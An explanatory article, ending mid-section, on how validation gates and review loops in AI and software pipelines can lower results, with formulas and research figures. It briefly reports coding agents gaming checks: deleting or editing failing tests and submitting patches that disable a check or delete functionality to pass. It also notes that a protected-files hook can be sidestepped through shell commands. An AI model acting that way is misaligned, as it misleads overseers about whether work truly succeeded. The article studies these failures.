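# Validation gates in automated pipelines: how a check added to improve quality can make results worse

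## What a validation gate is and what it changes

A validation gate is a check that an automated system's output must pass before it is used. Output that passes goes on to the next step, and output that fails is blocked or delayed. Software teams have long put such checks in front of releases. SonarSource's *Understanding quality gates*, a page from the manual of the code-analysis product SonarQube, defines a quality gate as a set of conditions that code passes or fails, which tells a team whether its project is ready for release. People who run systems built on large language models (LLMs, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants) now add gates to work that nobody reads line by line. They do this to improve the results, but sometimes the results get worse, which is puzzling to anyone who thinks a gate only removes bad output.

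### A pipeline before and after

A pipeline is an automated sequence of steps that produces an output, often in a loop and without a person approving each step. The producer is the part that makes the output. It may be a model, a search procedure, a training run, or an agent (a language model that works in a loop with tools such as a file editor and a command line).

Suppose an online shop hands its bug reports to a coding agent. For each report, the agent looks for the fault and submits a patch, a set of changes to the program's files. The patch goes straight into the shop's software. At the end of the month the owner counts how many of the bugs are gone, and that count is the score. Out of 100 reports (all the numbers for this shop are invented), the agent fixes 80 and gets 20 wrong.

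Now the owner adds a gate. A script runs the shop's automated tests on each patch, and only patches that pass every test go in.

The script is a gate because it decides whether the patch is accepted, rejected or sent back for repair, or whether the job ends. *VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026), a design for agents with built-in checking, requires that the verdict come from a component other than the one that made the output, and that the controller, the ordinary program that runs the loop, enforce it. A check that only gives the agent a list of complaints it may ignore is not a gate. Afoud and Wu use "gate" only for checks in fixed program logic and call a check made by asking a model a "judge". The wider sense of "gate" includes both, since either can hold up a patch.

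A gate can come before the end of a pipeline. Anthropic's guide *Building effective agents* gives an example in which a program checks an outline against set criteria before a model writes the document from it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes automatic checks on the user's request, on the final output and on the agent's use of tools.

### Kinds of check

Fixed rules and schemas require the fewest resources. A schema describes the form that data must take, for instance that every order has a date and a price above zero. Afoud and Wu point out that a fixed rule gives the same verdict each time on the same input, but that the verdict is not necessarily right, and that the rule passes any error it does not cover. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a user can attach a script called a hook that runs at a set moment. Anthropic's *Automate actions with hooks* includes a hook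 that blocks edits to a list of protected files, and warns that the agent can still change those files through shell commands. *Bounded Loops* (2026) uses the term "hollowing" for one version of this problem, in which output that has kept its structure but lost its content passes because the gate checks only structure.

Tests that run the output can catch faults that inspecting its form would miss. For the shop, a test might put two products in a basket and check that the total is right. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* (2026) divides a checking loop into four stages: execute, observe, compare with what the task asked for, and correct. It emphasizes observation most, and says this stage must use a different code path from the one that made the output, because many defects are invisible to the process that created them. Running without crashing is, on its own, weak evidence that a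 program works. *Scaffold, Fill, Verify* (Chaves, Novais and Calvache, 2026) describes a commercial system that writes programs to connect business software. The system's test harness records the data at chosen points during each run, so a run that ends with no data does not count as a success.

An LLM judge is a language model that grades or approves an output. It can handle questions that are hard to write as a rule, such as whether a patch addresses the customer's complaint. In Claude Code, a hook can put such a question to a model, which returns a yes or no with a reason. A more elaborate, still experimental version starts a second agent that can read the files and run the tests before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sketches a nightly bug-fixing loop in which one agent writes the patch, tests check it, and a separate review agent has to approve it. Afoud and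 Wu caution that a judge's power comes from the controller, which enforces the verdict whether or not the model is reliable.

A human reviewer can also act as the gate, but is slower than an automated check. OpenAI's version pauses the run until a person or a policy approves or rejects a sensitive action. Anthropic's guide recommends human review of coding agents' work even where automated tests exist, because tests verify that the code functions, while a person can see whether it suits the wider system.

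A score threshold turns a measurement into a pass-or-fail decision. TFX is a toolkit for building pipelines that train and deploy models. TensorFlow's *The Evaluator TFX Pipeline Component* explains that the Evaluator "blesses" a newly trained model if its measured performance is not lower than the baseline's. TensorFlow's *The Pusher TFX Pipeline Component* describes a second component, which checks for that blessing before it sends the model into production.

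### After a failed check

What the pipeline does after the gate rejects an output is a separate design choice, and it matters as much as the check. The pipeline can discard the output, but if that output was a patch for a bug, the bug stays open.

A gate can also retry, either by asking the producer for a new attempt or, if the check itself was at fault, by running the check again. The system of Chaves and colleagues sorts every message from its validator before acting on it. If the validator or a service behind it failed, the system repeats the call. It ignores messages that match known false errors about valid programs, and it doesn't count anything missing from the test environment against the program. Only the remaining errors lead to changes.

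Making those changes is called repair. In a repair loop, the gate sends the problems it finds back to a producer, which changes the output and submits it again. Anthropic's guide calls this pattern "evaluator-optimizer". In Claude Code, when a hook that judges the agent's work finds the task unfinished, the reason it returns becomes the agent's next instruction. Some gates sort problems by severity first. *Discovery Agents for Real-Time Analytics* (2026) describes a gate in which errors block generated code, warnings let it run with caveats, and rejected code can go back with feedback for another try.

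A repair loop needs a stopping point. Chaves and colleagues allow at most five cycles, and fewer if the set of errors no longer shrinks. Designs differ on what happens at the limit. In Afoud and Wu's design, the agent abstains and names the level at which the work failed. In Claude Code, if a hook blocks the agent eight times in a row from finishing, with no tool use in between, the system overrides the hook and ends the turn with a warning, even though the hook's check still hasn't passed.

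The last option is to restore the previous version. Chaves and colleagues do this when a repair fails its test. The accept-if-better loop also relies on it, keeping a change only when a score rises and otherwise reverting it. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes this loop for an agent that designs neural networks. The agent makes one change, trains the network, and commits the change if the metric beats the current best. Otherwise it reverts the change. *TDAD* (2026) uses two gates in a row. It reverts a change immediately if unit tests fail, then uses a benchmark score to decide whether to keep the change or roll it back. Unlike the basic loop, it keeps a change that ties, so that the search can explore.

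### The four outcomes

An output is good or bad, and the gate passes or rejects it. For the shop, a patch is good if it fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, whatever the tests report. Suppose the tests catch 12 of the 20 bad patches but also reject 8 of the 80 good ones, perhaps because one test fails at random and another checks for the old wording of an error message that the patch correctly changed.

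| | Gate passes it | Gate refuses it |
|---|---|---|
| **Good output** | Correct pass (72) | False rejection (8) |
| **Bad output** | False pass (8) | Correct refusal (12) |

A false rejection is a good output that the gate rejects, and a false pass is a bad output that it accepts. Statisticians who inspect batches of factory goods have long called the probability of rejecting a good batch the producer's risk, and the probability of accepting a bad one the consumer's risk.

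False rejections are harder to notice than false passes. A gate's log gives the column totals, 80 passed and 20 refused, but doesn't show how many patches in each column actually worked. False passes tend to surface later, when a customer complains. A false rejection may leave no trace, since nobody uses the refused patch and finds out that it worked.

Both errors can also occur when no check has run. GitHub, the code-hosting service, lets a project require certain checks before a change can merge. According to GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks*, if a filter skips an entire workflow because the change touches none of the relevant files, its checks stay "Pending" and block the merge, so a harmless change can get stuck. If a condition skips a single job, that job reports "Success", which can let a harmful change through. Gates can also break, and a setting can determine which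 of the two errors results. When a check fails to execute, OpenAI's guardrails software by default continues as if the check had found nothing, but in strict mode it raises an exception.

### A gate is an intervention on the whole system

The shop's gate classified 84 out of 100 patches correctly. That figure measures the check's accuracy, and it would be the same if the owner had run the tests on a folder of old patches and ignored the results. Using the check to block patches in the pipeline is an intervention, and it changes more than which patches get through.

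A validation gate changes which outputs survive, and later steps often build on those outputs. In an accept-if-better loop, every accepted version is the starting point for the next change, so one wrong verdict affects later versions. The gate also changes what the producer does next. The producer alters a rejected patch before resubmitting it, and an agent that has just read an error message works on the error message. This takes time and money away from other work. An agent limited to fifty steps that uses twenty to answer objections has thirty left for the bug. OpenAI notes that a check that must finish before the main agent starts adds delay, while running the check alongside the agent avoids the delay but may waste the agent's work.

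Finally, a gate changes which results people count. If rejected patches are left out of the records, the success rate rises even if no more bugs are fixed.

Through these changes, a gate can do harm by discarding good work, prompting repairs that make the work worse, blocking or slowing the job, shifting what the producer works towards, or favouring work that scored well by luck.

Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, describes this shift in what the producer works towards. In the wording that Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997) made familiar, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Nearly every gate measures a proxy, a quantity that stands in for the quality people want. The shop wants working software, for example, but the gate measures whether the tests pass. Once people or programs work to raise a measure, they find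 ways to do so without improving what it stands for. The crudest way for a coding agent is to edit the test. *TDAD* guards against that by making its evaluation script read-only and storing a digital fingerprint that would reveal any alteration.

### Three meanings of "worse"

Someone who reports that a pipeline got worse after they added a gate may mean any of three things, and the shop example shows how much these can differ.

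They may mean that the pipeline delivers fewer good outputs, in which case the gate did harm. The shop used to get 80 working fixes a month and now gets 72.

"Worse" may mean lower quality per delivered output. By that measure the shop gained, since 72 of the 80 patches that go in are good, which is 90 per cent, up from 80. Whether that is worth eight lost fixes depends on how much harm a botched patch does compared with an open bug, and a shop that takes card payments might answer differently from one that lists opening hours. Quality per delivered output can also fall, for example if the agent keeps changing a sound patch until it satisfies a faulty test and breaks the checkout.

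"Worse results" can also mean a lower reported score. For example, the agent may have been getting some patches to pass by deleting tests that failed. If a new gate forbids edits to the tests, the pass rate on the owner's dashboard will fall, even though the shop's software is no worse and quite possibly better. A score can also make results look better than they are. For the same month's work, the shop gets 90 per cent if it divides good patches by accepted patches, but 72 per cent if it divides them by bug reports. In their own comparison, Chaves and colleagues count a build as a failure if it yields nothing or was never tested. They point out that averaging only over the tested builds would favour whichever system gives up sooner.

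## Filtering: how an imperfect check can discard more value than it saves

The most direct way a gate can do harm is by throwing away good work. Whether stopping bad work is worth that loss depends on p, the share of the producer's outputs that are good; s, the chance that a good output passes; and f, the chance that a bad output passes. For the shop's patches and tests, p is 0.8, s is 0.9 and f is 0.4.

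### One attempt per task

An output is good and passes with probability ps, and it is bad and passes with probability (1 − p)f. The acceptance rate, a, is the sum:

a = ps + (1 − p)f

The good share among accepted outputs is ps/a. This is higher than p whenever s is higher than f, so any gate that passes good work more readily than bad work raises the quality of what the pipeline delivers. But if the producer gets one attempt and the pipeline discards whatever fails, the share of tasks that end with a good output is ps, which can't be higher than p, so a gate can only lower the number of good outputs.

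Suppose a producer is right 90 per cent of the time, and a gate passes 80 per cent of good outputs and 30 per cent of bad ones (p = 0.9, s = 0.8, f = 0.3). The acceptance rate is 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.75. Of the accepted outputs, 96 per cent are good, up from 90 per cent without the gate. But the pipeline delivers good work on only 72 per cent of tasks, bad work on 3 per cent and nothing on the remaining 25 per cent. Per 100 tasks, the gate discards 18 good outputs to stop 7 bad ones.

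Suppose a good output is worth 1, a bad one costs c, and an undelivered task counts as zero (which is generous to a gate that blocks an action other work is waiting for). The gate then pays only if

c > p(1 − s) / ((1 − p)(1 − f))

Here the threshold is 18/7, or about 2.6. For the shop it is 8/12, so the shop's gate is worth having if a botched patch does at least two-thirds as much harm as a good fix does good. The threshold depends heavily on the producer's quality, so a gate that made sense with a weak model can make results worse after an upgrade. If the 90 per cent producer improves to 99 per cent and the gate's error rates stay the same, a bad output has to do 28 times as much harm as a good one does good before the gate is worth having.

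Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured the loss from gating a single attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bug reports from open-source Python projects. An agent had already made at least 22 attempts at nearly every issue, so Iyengar could score the same stored attempts with and without a gate. The gate was a language model that estimated the probability that a patch was correct and rejected patches that scored below 0.5. With one attempt per issue, the gate lowered the share of issues resolved from 32.5 to 25.1 per cent, because it rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to fall back on. This measure does not count the wrong patches the gate stopped, so it shows the loss of correct work but not whether the gate was worthwhile overall.

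### Retrying after a rejection

Most pipelines try again. Suppose the producer makes up to k independent attempts and the pipeline delivers the first one that passes. The chance that the first j − 1 attempts all fail and attempt j is a good output that passes is (1 − a)^(j−1) × ps. Adding these up for j from 1 to k gives the share of tasks that end with a good output:

ps(1 − (1 − a)^k) / a

Iyengar proves the same formula for a pipeline that draws all k outputs at once and picks at random among those that pass. As k grows, the result approaches but never exceeds ps/a, the share of accepted outputs that are good.

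In the example, allowing up to two attempts per task brings good deliveries back to exactly 90 per cent, the level without a gate. Allowing up to three raises them to 94.5 per cent, with bad deliveries at 3.9 per cent and 1.6 per cent of tasks undelivered. This takes only about 1.3 attempts per task on average. With three attempts, the same check that lost 18 good outputs per 100 tasks now adds 4.5 compared with having no gate.

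Iyengar's SWE-bench comparison shows the same reversal. The paper's proposed method, which chooses settings from a small labelled sample, used no gate with one attempt, a lenient pass mark with two and a stricter one with four or more. Averaged over budgets from one to sixteen attempts, the fixed pass mark of 0.5 fell 2.6 percentage points short of the best available setting, while having no gate fell 3.6 points short.

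### Rejections that repeat

The retry formula applies only if rejections of good outputs are independent across attempts. This is roughly true of a test that fails at random, since it will probably pass next time. But if fixing a bug requires changing an error message, a test that checks for the old wording will reject every correct patch, however often the agent tries.

If the same gate still passes 80 per cent of good outputs overall, but rejects every good output on one fifth of tasks (s = 0) and none on the rest (s = 1), three attempts deliver good work on only 77.4 per cent of tasks.

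| Per 100 tasks (p = 0.9, s = 0.8, f = 0.3) | Good | Bad | Nothing delivered |
|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Gate, one attempt | 72 | 3 | 25 |
| Gate, three attempts, random false rejections | 94.5 | 3.9 | 1.6 |
| Gate, three attempts, false rejections on the same fifth of tasks | 77.4 | 4.3 | 18.3 |

The pipeline in the last row delivers 12.6 fewer good outputs and 5.7 fewer bad ones than it would with no gate. The gate is therefore worthwhile only if a bad output does more than about 2.2 times as much harm as a good one does good. Further attempts make the results worse, because only bad work can pass on the affected tasks. By the sixteenth attempt, bad deliveries exceed the 10 per cent that the pipeline produced with no gate. Measuring the gate's average accuracy would give the same figure for both three-attempt rows.

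How often this happens is less clear. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (first circulated as *Inference Scaling fLaws*), treat false rejections as the lesser problem, since a pipeline can generate more attempts. They grant that a checker might reject every correct solution to a task, but say it is unclear whether this happens in practice. Their appendix describes what looks like a case. On 28 of the 378 tasks then in MBPP+, a set of short Python problems with extended tests, every solution from every model that passed the basic tests failed the extended ones. The main cause was a comparison function in the checker that raised errors on very large numbers. Stroebl and colleagues dropped those tasks from their analysis, but a working pipeline with the same checker would have kept retrying them.

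Overly narrow tests are a more ordinary cause of wrongly rejected work. OpenAI notes that coding benchmark tests taken from a project's own pull requests (proposed code changes) can be too strict because developers wrote them to validate one specific change. A correct fix that uses a different approach then fails every time.

The producer's attempts aren't independent either. Averaged across problems in the MATH benchmark, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly 27 per cent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, it would solve 96 per cent of them at least once in ten tries. Iyengar puts the actual figure at 61 per cent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems.

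Adding more judges has the same problem when they share blind spots. Iyengar tested eight LLM judges on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and found that a third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of them. Replacing one judge's verdict with a majority of nine randomly assigned calls raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7 to 53.4 per cent, and the share of tasks ending in a correct answer barely changed. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, the judges' errors overlapped less, and the nine calls raised that share by 1.2 to 4.8 percentage points, depending on how many answers there were to choose from.

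### When good outputs are rare

Retrying carries the opposite risk when the producer is usually wrong. If a producer is right 10 per cent of the time and its work goes through the same gate (p = 0.1, s = 0.8, f = 0.3), one attempt delivers good work on 8 per cent of tasks and bad work on 27 per cent. If the pipeline retries until an output passes, every task gets an output, but 77 per cent of those outputs are bad. That is still better than the raw output, which is 90 per cent bad, but anyone who reads a pass as a sign of quality will usually be wrong.

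On a single task, a passing output is as likely to be good on the hundredth attempt as on the first, but across many tasks the odds get worse with each attempt. Stroebl and colleagues illustrate this with a model based on Llama 3.1 8B's results on HumanEval, another benchmark of short Python problems. In the model, 58 per cent of tasks are easy and the producer gets them right 87 per cent of the time; the rest are hard and it gets them right 13 per cent of the time. The gate passes every correct solution and a quarter of the wrong ones, so 16 per cent of the solutions accepted on the first attempt are wrong. Most of the easy tasks are then finished, which leaves mainly hard ones to retry. The wrong share among newly accepted solutions rises to 42 per cent on the second attempt and 58 per cent on the third.

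They then ran the experiment on real solutions. For each HumanEval task, they collected 200 solutions per model, used the benchmark's own tests as the gate, and checked whether the accepted solutions were correct with HumanEval+'s much larger test suite. A correct delivery earned 1 point, a false pass lost between 0 and 8 points, and an undelivered task scored zero. They replayed the attempts in 1,000 random orders. When a false pass lost 4 points, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models shown, from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even though there was no penalty for making more attempts. When the penalty for a false pass was high enough, the best number was zero.

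Stroebl and colleagues state several limits to this result. For some models, the share of false passes rose only slowly with more attempts, and the best number of attempts was then much higher at low costs. They found no intuitive reason for the difference. Their gate also never rejected a correct answer, so the experiment covers only the effect of false passes. The tasks are short exercises that are easy for current models.

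They note that the ceiling of ps/a also means a weak model cannot catch up by retrying if a strong model's first answer is right more often than the weak model's accepted answers are. In their data, weaker models had lower ceilings because a larger share of their accepted solutions were wrong. That share is different from f, the chance that a given wrong solution passes, which Iyengar found was higher for stronger models. On HumanEval+, wrong solutions passed the basic tests 1.5 per cent of the time when they came from Vicuna-7B, a small early model, and 31 per cent of the time when they came from GPT-4o. Stronger models make fewer mistakes, but their mistakes are harder to catch, so f has to be measured again whenever the producer changes.

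Work from 2026 mostly supports the warning about false passes. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), a study of how to collect examples for training models in mathematical reasoning, derives the chance that an accepted answer is wrong and shows that this chance rises with the number of attempts the model needed before one passed. Its measurements follow the same pattern.

Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, mainly replayed stored samples to study how to divide a fixed budget of attempts among many problems. On the hardest set, steering attempts towards problems that a related model could solve raised the share solved from 14 to 27 per cent. Gains of this kind persisted when the checker wrongly rejected 20 per cent of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it wrongly accepted 5 per cent of incorrect ones. The false pass rate has to be well below the producer's success rate, which is tiny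 on hard problems.

A check that accepts a wrong answer also prevents a retry that might have corrected it. Rykhtik (2026), in *Verification-Gated Redraw and Repair for Local Small Language Models*, gave two small models 72 programming tasks and allowed one fresh attempt if the first answer failed a set of public checks. Success rose from 51.4 to 59.7 per cent for one model and from 55.6 to 62.5 per cent for the other. The comparison was paired, but with a single run per task, neither gain was statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Rykhtik found no false rejections, but the checks accepted 25 wrong answers from one model and 11 from the other, partly because 16 of the 40 Python problems had no runnable examples and the check could only confirm that the code loaded. Even if every retry had succeeded, the wrong first answers that passed would have limited the two models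 to 76.4 and 87.5 per cent. When both attempts failed the checks, the pipeline kept the second answer, a design worth copying because a false rejection could trigger an extra attempt but could not leave a task without an answer.

### Patches that pass the tests and are still wrong

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem years before language models wrote patches. Systems such as GenProg, RSRepair and AE generated large numbers of candidate changes to a faulty program and accepted one that made the program pass its tests. Such a patch is called "plausible", and for a long time researchers mostly reported how many plausible patches a system found. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) re-examined the patches reported for those three systems. They found that the overwhelming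 majority were incorrect, and that most did not pass the tests but had been accepted because of errors in the software that ran the evaluation.

Instead, the overwhelming majority of the accepted patches were equivalent to a single change that deleted functionality, according to the paper's supplementary material. If a feature crashes on a test input, deleting the feature stops the crash. To demonstrate this, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a system that can only delete functionality. It produced at least as many plausible patches as the three earlier systems, and more correct ones.

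Some of these false passes did more damage than the bugs they replaced might have. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation* (2016) lists new security vulnerabilities, memory leaks and the loss of core functions among the effects of accepted patches. It attributes the poor results partly to the fact that some of the early systems searched among candidates that included very few correct patches. In the formula, p was close to zero, so a test suite with even a modest f would let through mostly wrong patches. Much of the later research tried to lower f by generating extra tests, as *Evaluating Representation Learning of Code Changes for Predicting Patch Correctness* (2020) recounts.

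Coding agents have a far higher p, so a smaller proportion of their passes are false. Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, audited patches from three agents that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. The benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed when they fixed the bug. When Wang and colleagues ran each project's full tests, 7.8 per cent of the passing patches failed. They then generated new tests to compare each patch with the developers' fix, and 29.6 per cent behaved differently. A difference isn't always an error, so they inspected 77 of the divergent patches by hand and judged 28.6 per cent of those certainly incorrect. From this they estimate that about 11 per cent of all passing patches are wrong. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites an earlier manual analysis of 251 patches from an agent running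 GPT-4, which found that 12.75 per cent were incorrect but still passed.

In one example, a user of the mathematics library SymPy reported that creating a point sometimes failed with an error about imaginary coordinates when there were none. The developers corrected the faulty check. The agent's patch instead turned the check off in that situation, which removed the error but also let through points that did have imaginary coordinates.

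The gap is wider by a stricter standard. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that project maintainers would not merge roughly half of the test-passing patches written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025, even after allowing for inconsistency in the maintainers' own decisions. METR does not read this as a fixed limit on the agents because, unlike human developers, they had no chance to revise their work after feedback. A maintainer's decision can also depend on more than whether the code works, so this figure and Wang's 11 per cent measure different things. Both studies audited what a gate accepted, without comparing pipelines with and without the gate, so they provide evidence of false passes but no estimate of the tests' net effect.

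### Quality filters on training text

Developers of language models apply gates to text as well as to programs. Much of their training data comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. A common way to clean it is to train a small classifier to distinguish ordinary pages from a trusted collection, then keep the pages that look most like the trusted ones. This is a fairly pure case of filtering because the text is already written, so no producer can adapt to the check.

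Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested such a filter at six levels of strictness, discarding from 41 to 93 per cent of documents, and trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters at each level. The classifier's trusted collection was OpenWebText2, a set of web pages that Reddit users had linked to. As the filter got stricter, average accuracy on 13 tasks rose at first and then fell. On almost every task, another model did better than the one trained on the most heavily filtered text, although some tasks showed no clear trend.

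Every training set in this controlled comparison was 40 gigabytes, so a stricter filter worked through more of the archive to fill it. This is equivalent to allowing unlimited retries. If the filter had been discarding good pages at random, it would have replaced them with other good pages and the model would have been no worse, so the losses must have been systematic. Gao's explanation is that the classifier measured resemblance to OpenWebText2, a proxy for quality, so strict filtering removed whole kinds of good writing that did not resemble it. A second experiment supports this. The proportion of book-like text in the training sets stayed roughly level until the filter was discarding about 60 per cent of documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts dropped even earlier. Gao tested one classifier and did not expect the exact thresholds to apply to others.

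Later work found that filters often do help, so the decline Gao found depends on how strict the filter is and which trusted collection it uses. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared several quality filters and got the best results from a simple classifier of the same type. In *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025) trained models of 350 million parameters on text filtered using five different trusted collections. With four of them, accuracy on a school science test generally kept improving as the filter got stricter. With the fifth, a collection of mathematical web pages, accuracy dipped when the filter became too strict, probably because the surviving text was too specialised. They also found that a strict filter could leave a model worse at predicting the trusted collection's own text than a model trained on unfiltered pages. The classifier favours pages that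 are unlike the general archive, and these are not necessarily typical of the trusted collection.

All of these experiments assumed a supply of text large enough to replace whatever the filter threw out. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) dropped that assumption in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*. They applied five filters to a fixed pool of about 670 million tokens (word fragments), keeping between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of it. They then trained models of many sizes for as long as it helped, repeating the text when it ran out. Small models did better on most of the filtered sets. But models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered pool than on any of the filtered sets. Large enough models even improved when the researchers added pages with the words in random order.

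A filter that discards half the pool removes some data that a large enough model could have used, and no retry will recover it. However, Mohri and colleagues project that for a 240-trillion-token version of Common Crawl, training on everything would start to beat training on data from one standard filter only at around 10^30 arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times the largest training run they cite. Below that level, they expect filtering to remain worthwhile.

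## Repair: how acting on a reviewer's objections can break correct work

A pipeline that sends rejected work back for repair can recover a good patch that it would otherwise have discarded. But whoever edits the patch to meet the objection may introduce a new fault, which can't happen when the patch is discarded. Repair therefore helps only if it fixes more failures than it creates.

### Fixes against breakages

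Let p again be the share of outputs that are correct before the review. Let r be the fix rate, the share of failures that repair turns into successes, and b the breakage rate, the share of correct outputs that it turns into failures. The share of correct outputs then changes by

(1 − p)r − pb

This is a gain only if

b < r(1 − p)/p

When half of the outputs are correct, repair improves the results as long as the breakage rate is below the fix rate. In *Correction and Corruption*, Reitich (2026) calculates how quickly this limit tightens as the share of correct outputs rises. At 75 per cent correct, the breakage rate has to stay below a third of the fix rate, and at 95 per cent below a nineteenth. At 95 per cent, even repair that fixes every failure makes the results worse if it also breaks more than about 5 per cent of the correct work.

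Suppose the shop adds a reviewer whose objections lead the agent to fix half of its bad patches and break 5 per cent of its good ones. If the agent gets 80 patches in 100 right, it fixes ten and breaks four. If the owner switches to an agent that gets 95 right and the two rates stay the same, the new agent fixes two or three and breaks almost five.

In a loop that changes only what the gate rejects, the breakage rate is the chance that the gate flags a correct output times the chance that the rewrite spoils it. The fix rate is the chance that the gate flags a wrong output times the chance that the rewrite corrects it. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (2026) treats the two factors in each rate separately. The shop's tests reject 8 of the 80 good patches. If rewriting spoils a quarter of those, the shop loses two, whereas discarding them would have lost all eight.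 The chance of a successful rewrite depends on what information comes with the flag. According to the same paper, if a model never learned the correct fact, telling it that its answer is wrong without supplying that fact fixes almost nothing.

### A weaker reviewer and a stronger writer

In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that counts both kinds of change. They gave 116 medium and hard programming-contest problems to two coding models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's Codex GPT-5.5. Each model wrote solutions alone, then reviewed its own drafts and the other's. The reviewer read the problem and the draft but could not run code. It had to return a final program, which could be the draft unchanged. Hidden tests decided whether each program was correct.

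| Writer | Reviewer | Failures fixed | Correct solutions broken | Pass rate before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Claude | 26 of 33 | 5 of 83 | 71.6% → 89.7% |
| Codex | Codex | 21 of 33 | 6 of 83 | 71.6% → 84.5% |
| Claude | Claude | 3 of 10 | 3 of 106 | 91.4% → 91.4% |
| Claude | Codex | 3 of 10 | 13 of 106 | 91.4% → 82.8% |

Claude alone solved 106 of the 116 problems. Codex's review fixed three of the ten failures but broke 13 correct solutions, reducing the total to 96. This loss was only just statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Both gains for Codex's drafts were also significant.

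Part of the loss arose because most of Claude's drafts were already correct, which left few failures to fix and many correct solutions to break. When Codex reviewed its own drafts, it fixed 64 per cent of the failures and broke 7 per cent of the correct solutions, a net gain of 15. At the same rates, review of Claude's drafts would have fixed about six solutions and broken about eight. In the experiment, review also did worse on Claude's drafts, fixing only 30 per cent of the failures and breaking 12 per cent of the correct solutions.

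Xiang and colleagues suggest that Claude had already caught most of the errors a reader could find, which left a reviewer little to do except rewrite. In one case they inspected, Codex replaced a working moving-median method with one that failed the hidden tests. The more successful reviews tended to keep the draft's structure and repair one detail, though the researchers read only a few examples and did not count rewrites. They may have encouraged rewriting by not telling the reviewer to decide first whether the draft needed any change. At least one fix was trivial, since the reviewer only removed formatting marks that had prevented the evaluator from reading the program.

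In *Your AI-coding agents might need an org chart* (LeadDev, 2026), Xiang said that the reviewer should always be the more capable model. But Codex improved its own drafts by 12.9 percentage points, so a reviewer can help without being more capable than the writer. The results also give a reason to skip review, because Claude working alone did better than Codex with Claude as its reviewer and cost $0.23 per problem instead of $0.44. The experiment covers only one pair of models and short self-contained programs. Because the two models differ in skill, it cannot separate the effect of who reviews whom from the effect of the starting pass rate.

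Reitich found a similar asymmetry with small models and 500 arithmetic problems. Llama 3.2 solved 83.8 per cent of them alone. When it solved them again alongside a worked solution from the weaker Mistral, it corrected 32 wrong answers but changed 114 correct ones to wrong, and its score fell to 67.4 per cent. With the roles reversed, Mistral corrected 263 answers, got 10 wrong that it had previously solved, and rose from 34.6 to 85.2 per cent. Neither model was given an objection to its answers, so exposure to the weaker model's solutions was enough to lower the stronger model's score.

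### Models that review their own answers

Claude's review of its own drafts, with three fixes and three breakages, resembles an older result. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) found that the models of the time struggled to correct their own reasoning without outside feedback and sometimes did worse after trying. GPT-4 solved 191 of 200 school mathematics problems correctly at first, and 183 after reviewing its answers.

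Those totals don't show how many answers changed in each direction, but Reitich derives limits from them. GPT-4 had only nine wrong answers to fix, so it must have spoiled between 8 and 17 correct ones. Huang and colleagues also tried a procedure that used the answer key to leave correct answers alone. GPT-4 then got 195 answers right, so it fixed exactly four and spoiled none. A working pipeline can't use this procedure because it has no answer key, but the result shows that GPT-4 could fix some of its errors when it had no chance to spoil correct answers.

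Results since then have been mixed. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) compared first and revised answers from 29 models with downloadable weights, many of them a generation or more old. Revision lowered accuracy for 20 of 28 models on yes-or-no reading questions, for 10 of 28 on school mathematics and for 9 of 26 on a test of causal reasoning. Models that started with low accuracy gained the most. Llama-3.1-8B rose from 17.4 to 43.0 per cent on the mathematics problems. Revision fixed 381 of its answers and broke 44, or 19 per cent of those it had right at first. Breaking right answers at that rate would greatly lower the accuracy of a strong model, which has few wrong answers to fix.

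More recent models can also improve their answers on review, but not reliably. *SIRIS* (2026) tests whether models notice when errors in a simulator undermine a recommendation based on it. On review, GPT-5.6 Sol corrected 31 choices and introduced 10 new errors. GPT-5.6 Terra corrected 17 and introduced 15, a net gain of two.

The fix rate may also fall as models improve, which would narrow the margin further. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. In its sample, calculation slips made up 62 per cent of GPT-3.5's errors and 22 per cent of a stronger DeepSeek model's. A model can often catch such slips by checking again. Most of the other errors were in the problem setup or the logic. Results from a few older models can't establish a general rule, but Codex's lower fix rate on Claude's failures fits the idea.

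Outside feedback does not guarantee a fix either. *CCTU* (2026), a benchmark for using software tools under complex constraints, gives models detailed messages about the rules they have broken. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest correction rate, at 65 per cent. Every other model was below 60 per cent, and OpenAI's o3 was at 19 per cent.

### Valid objections and careless repairs

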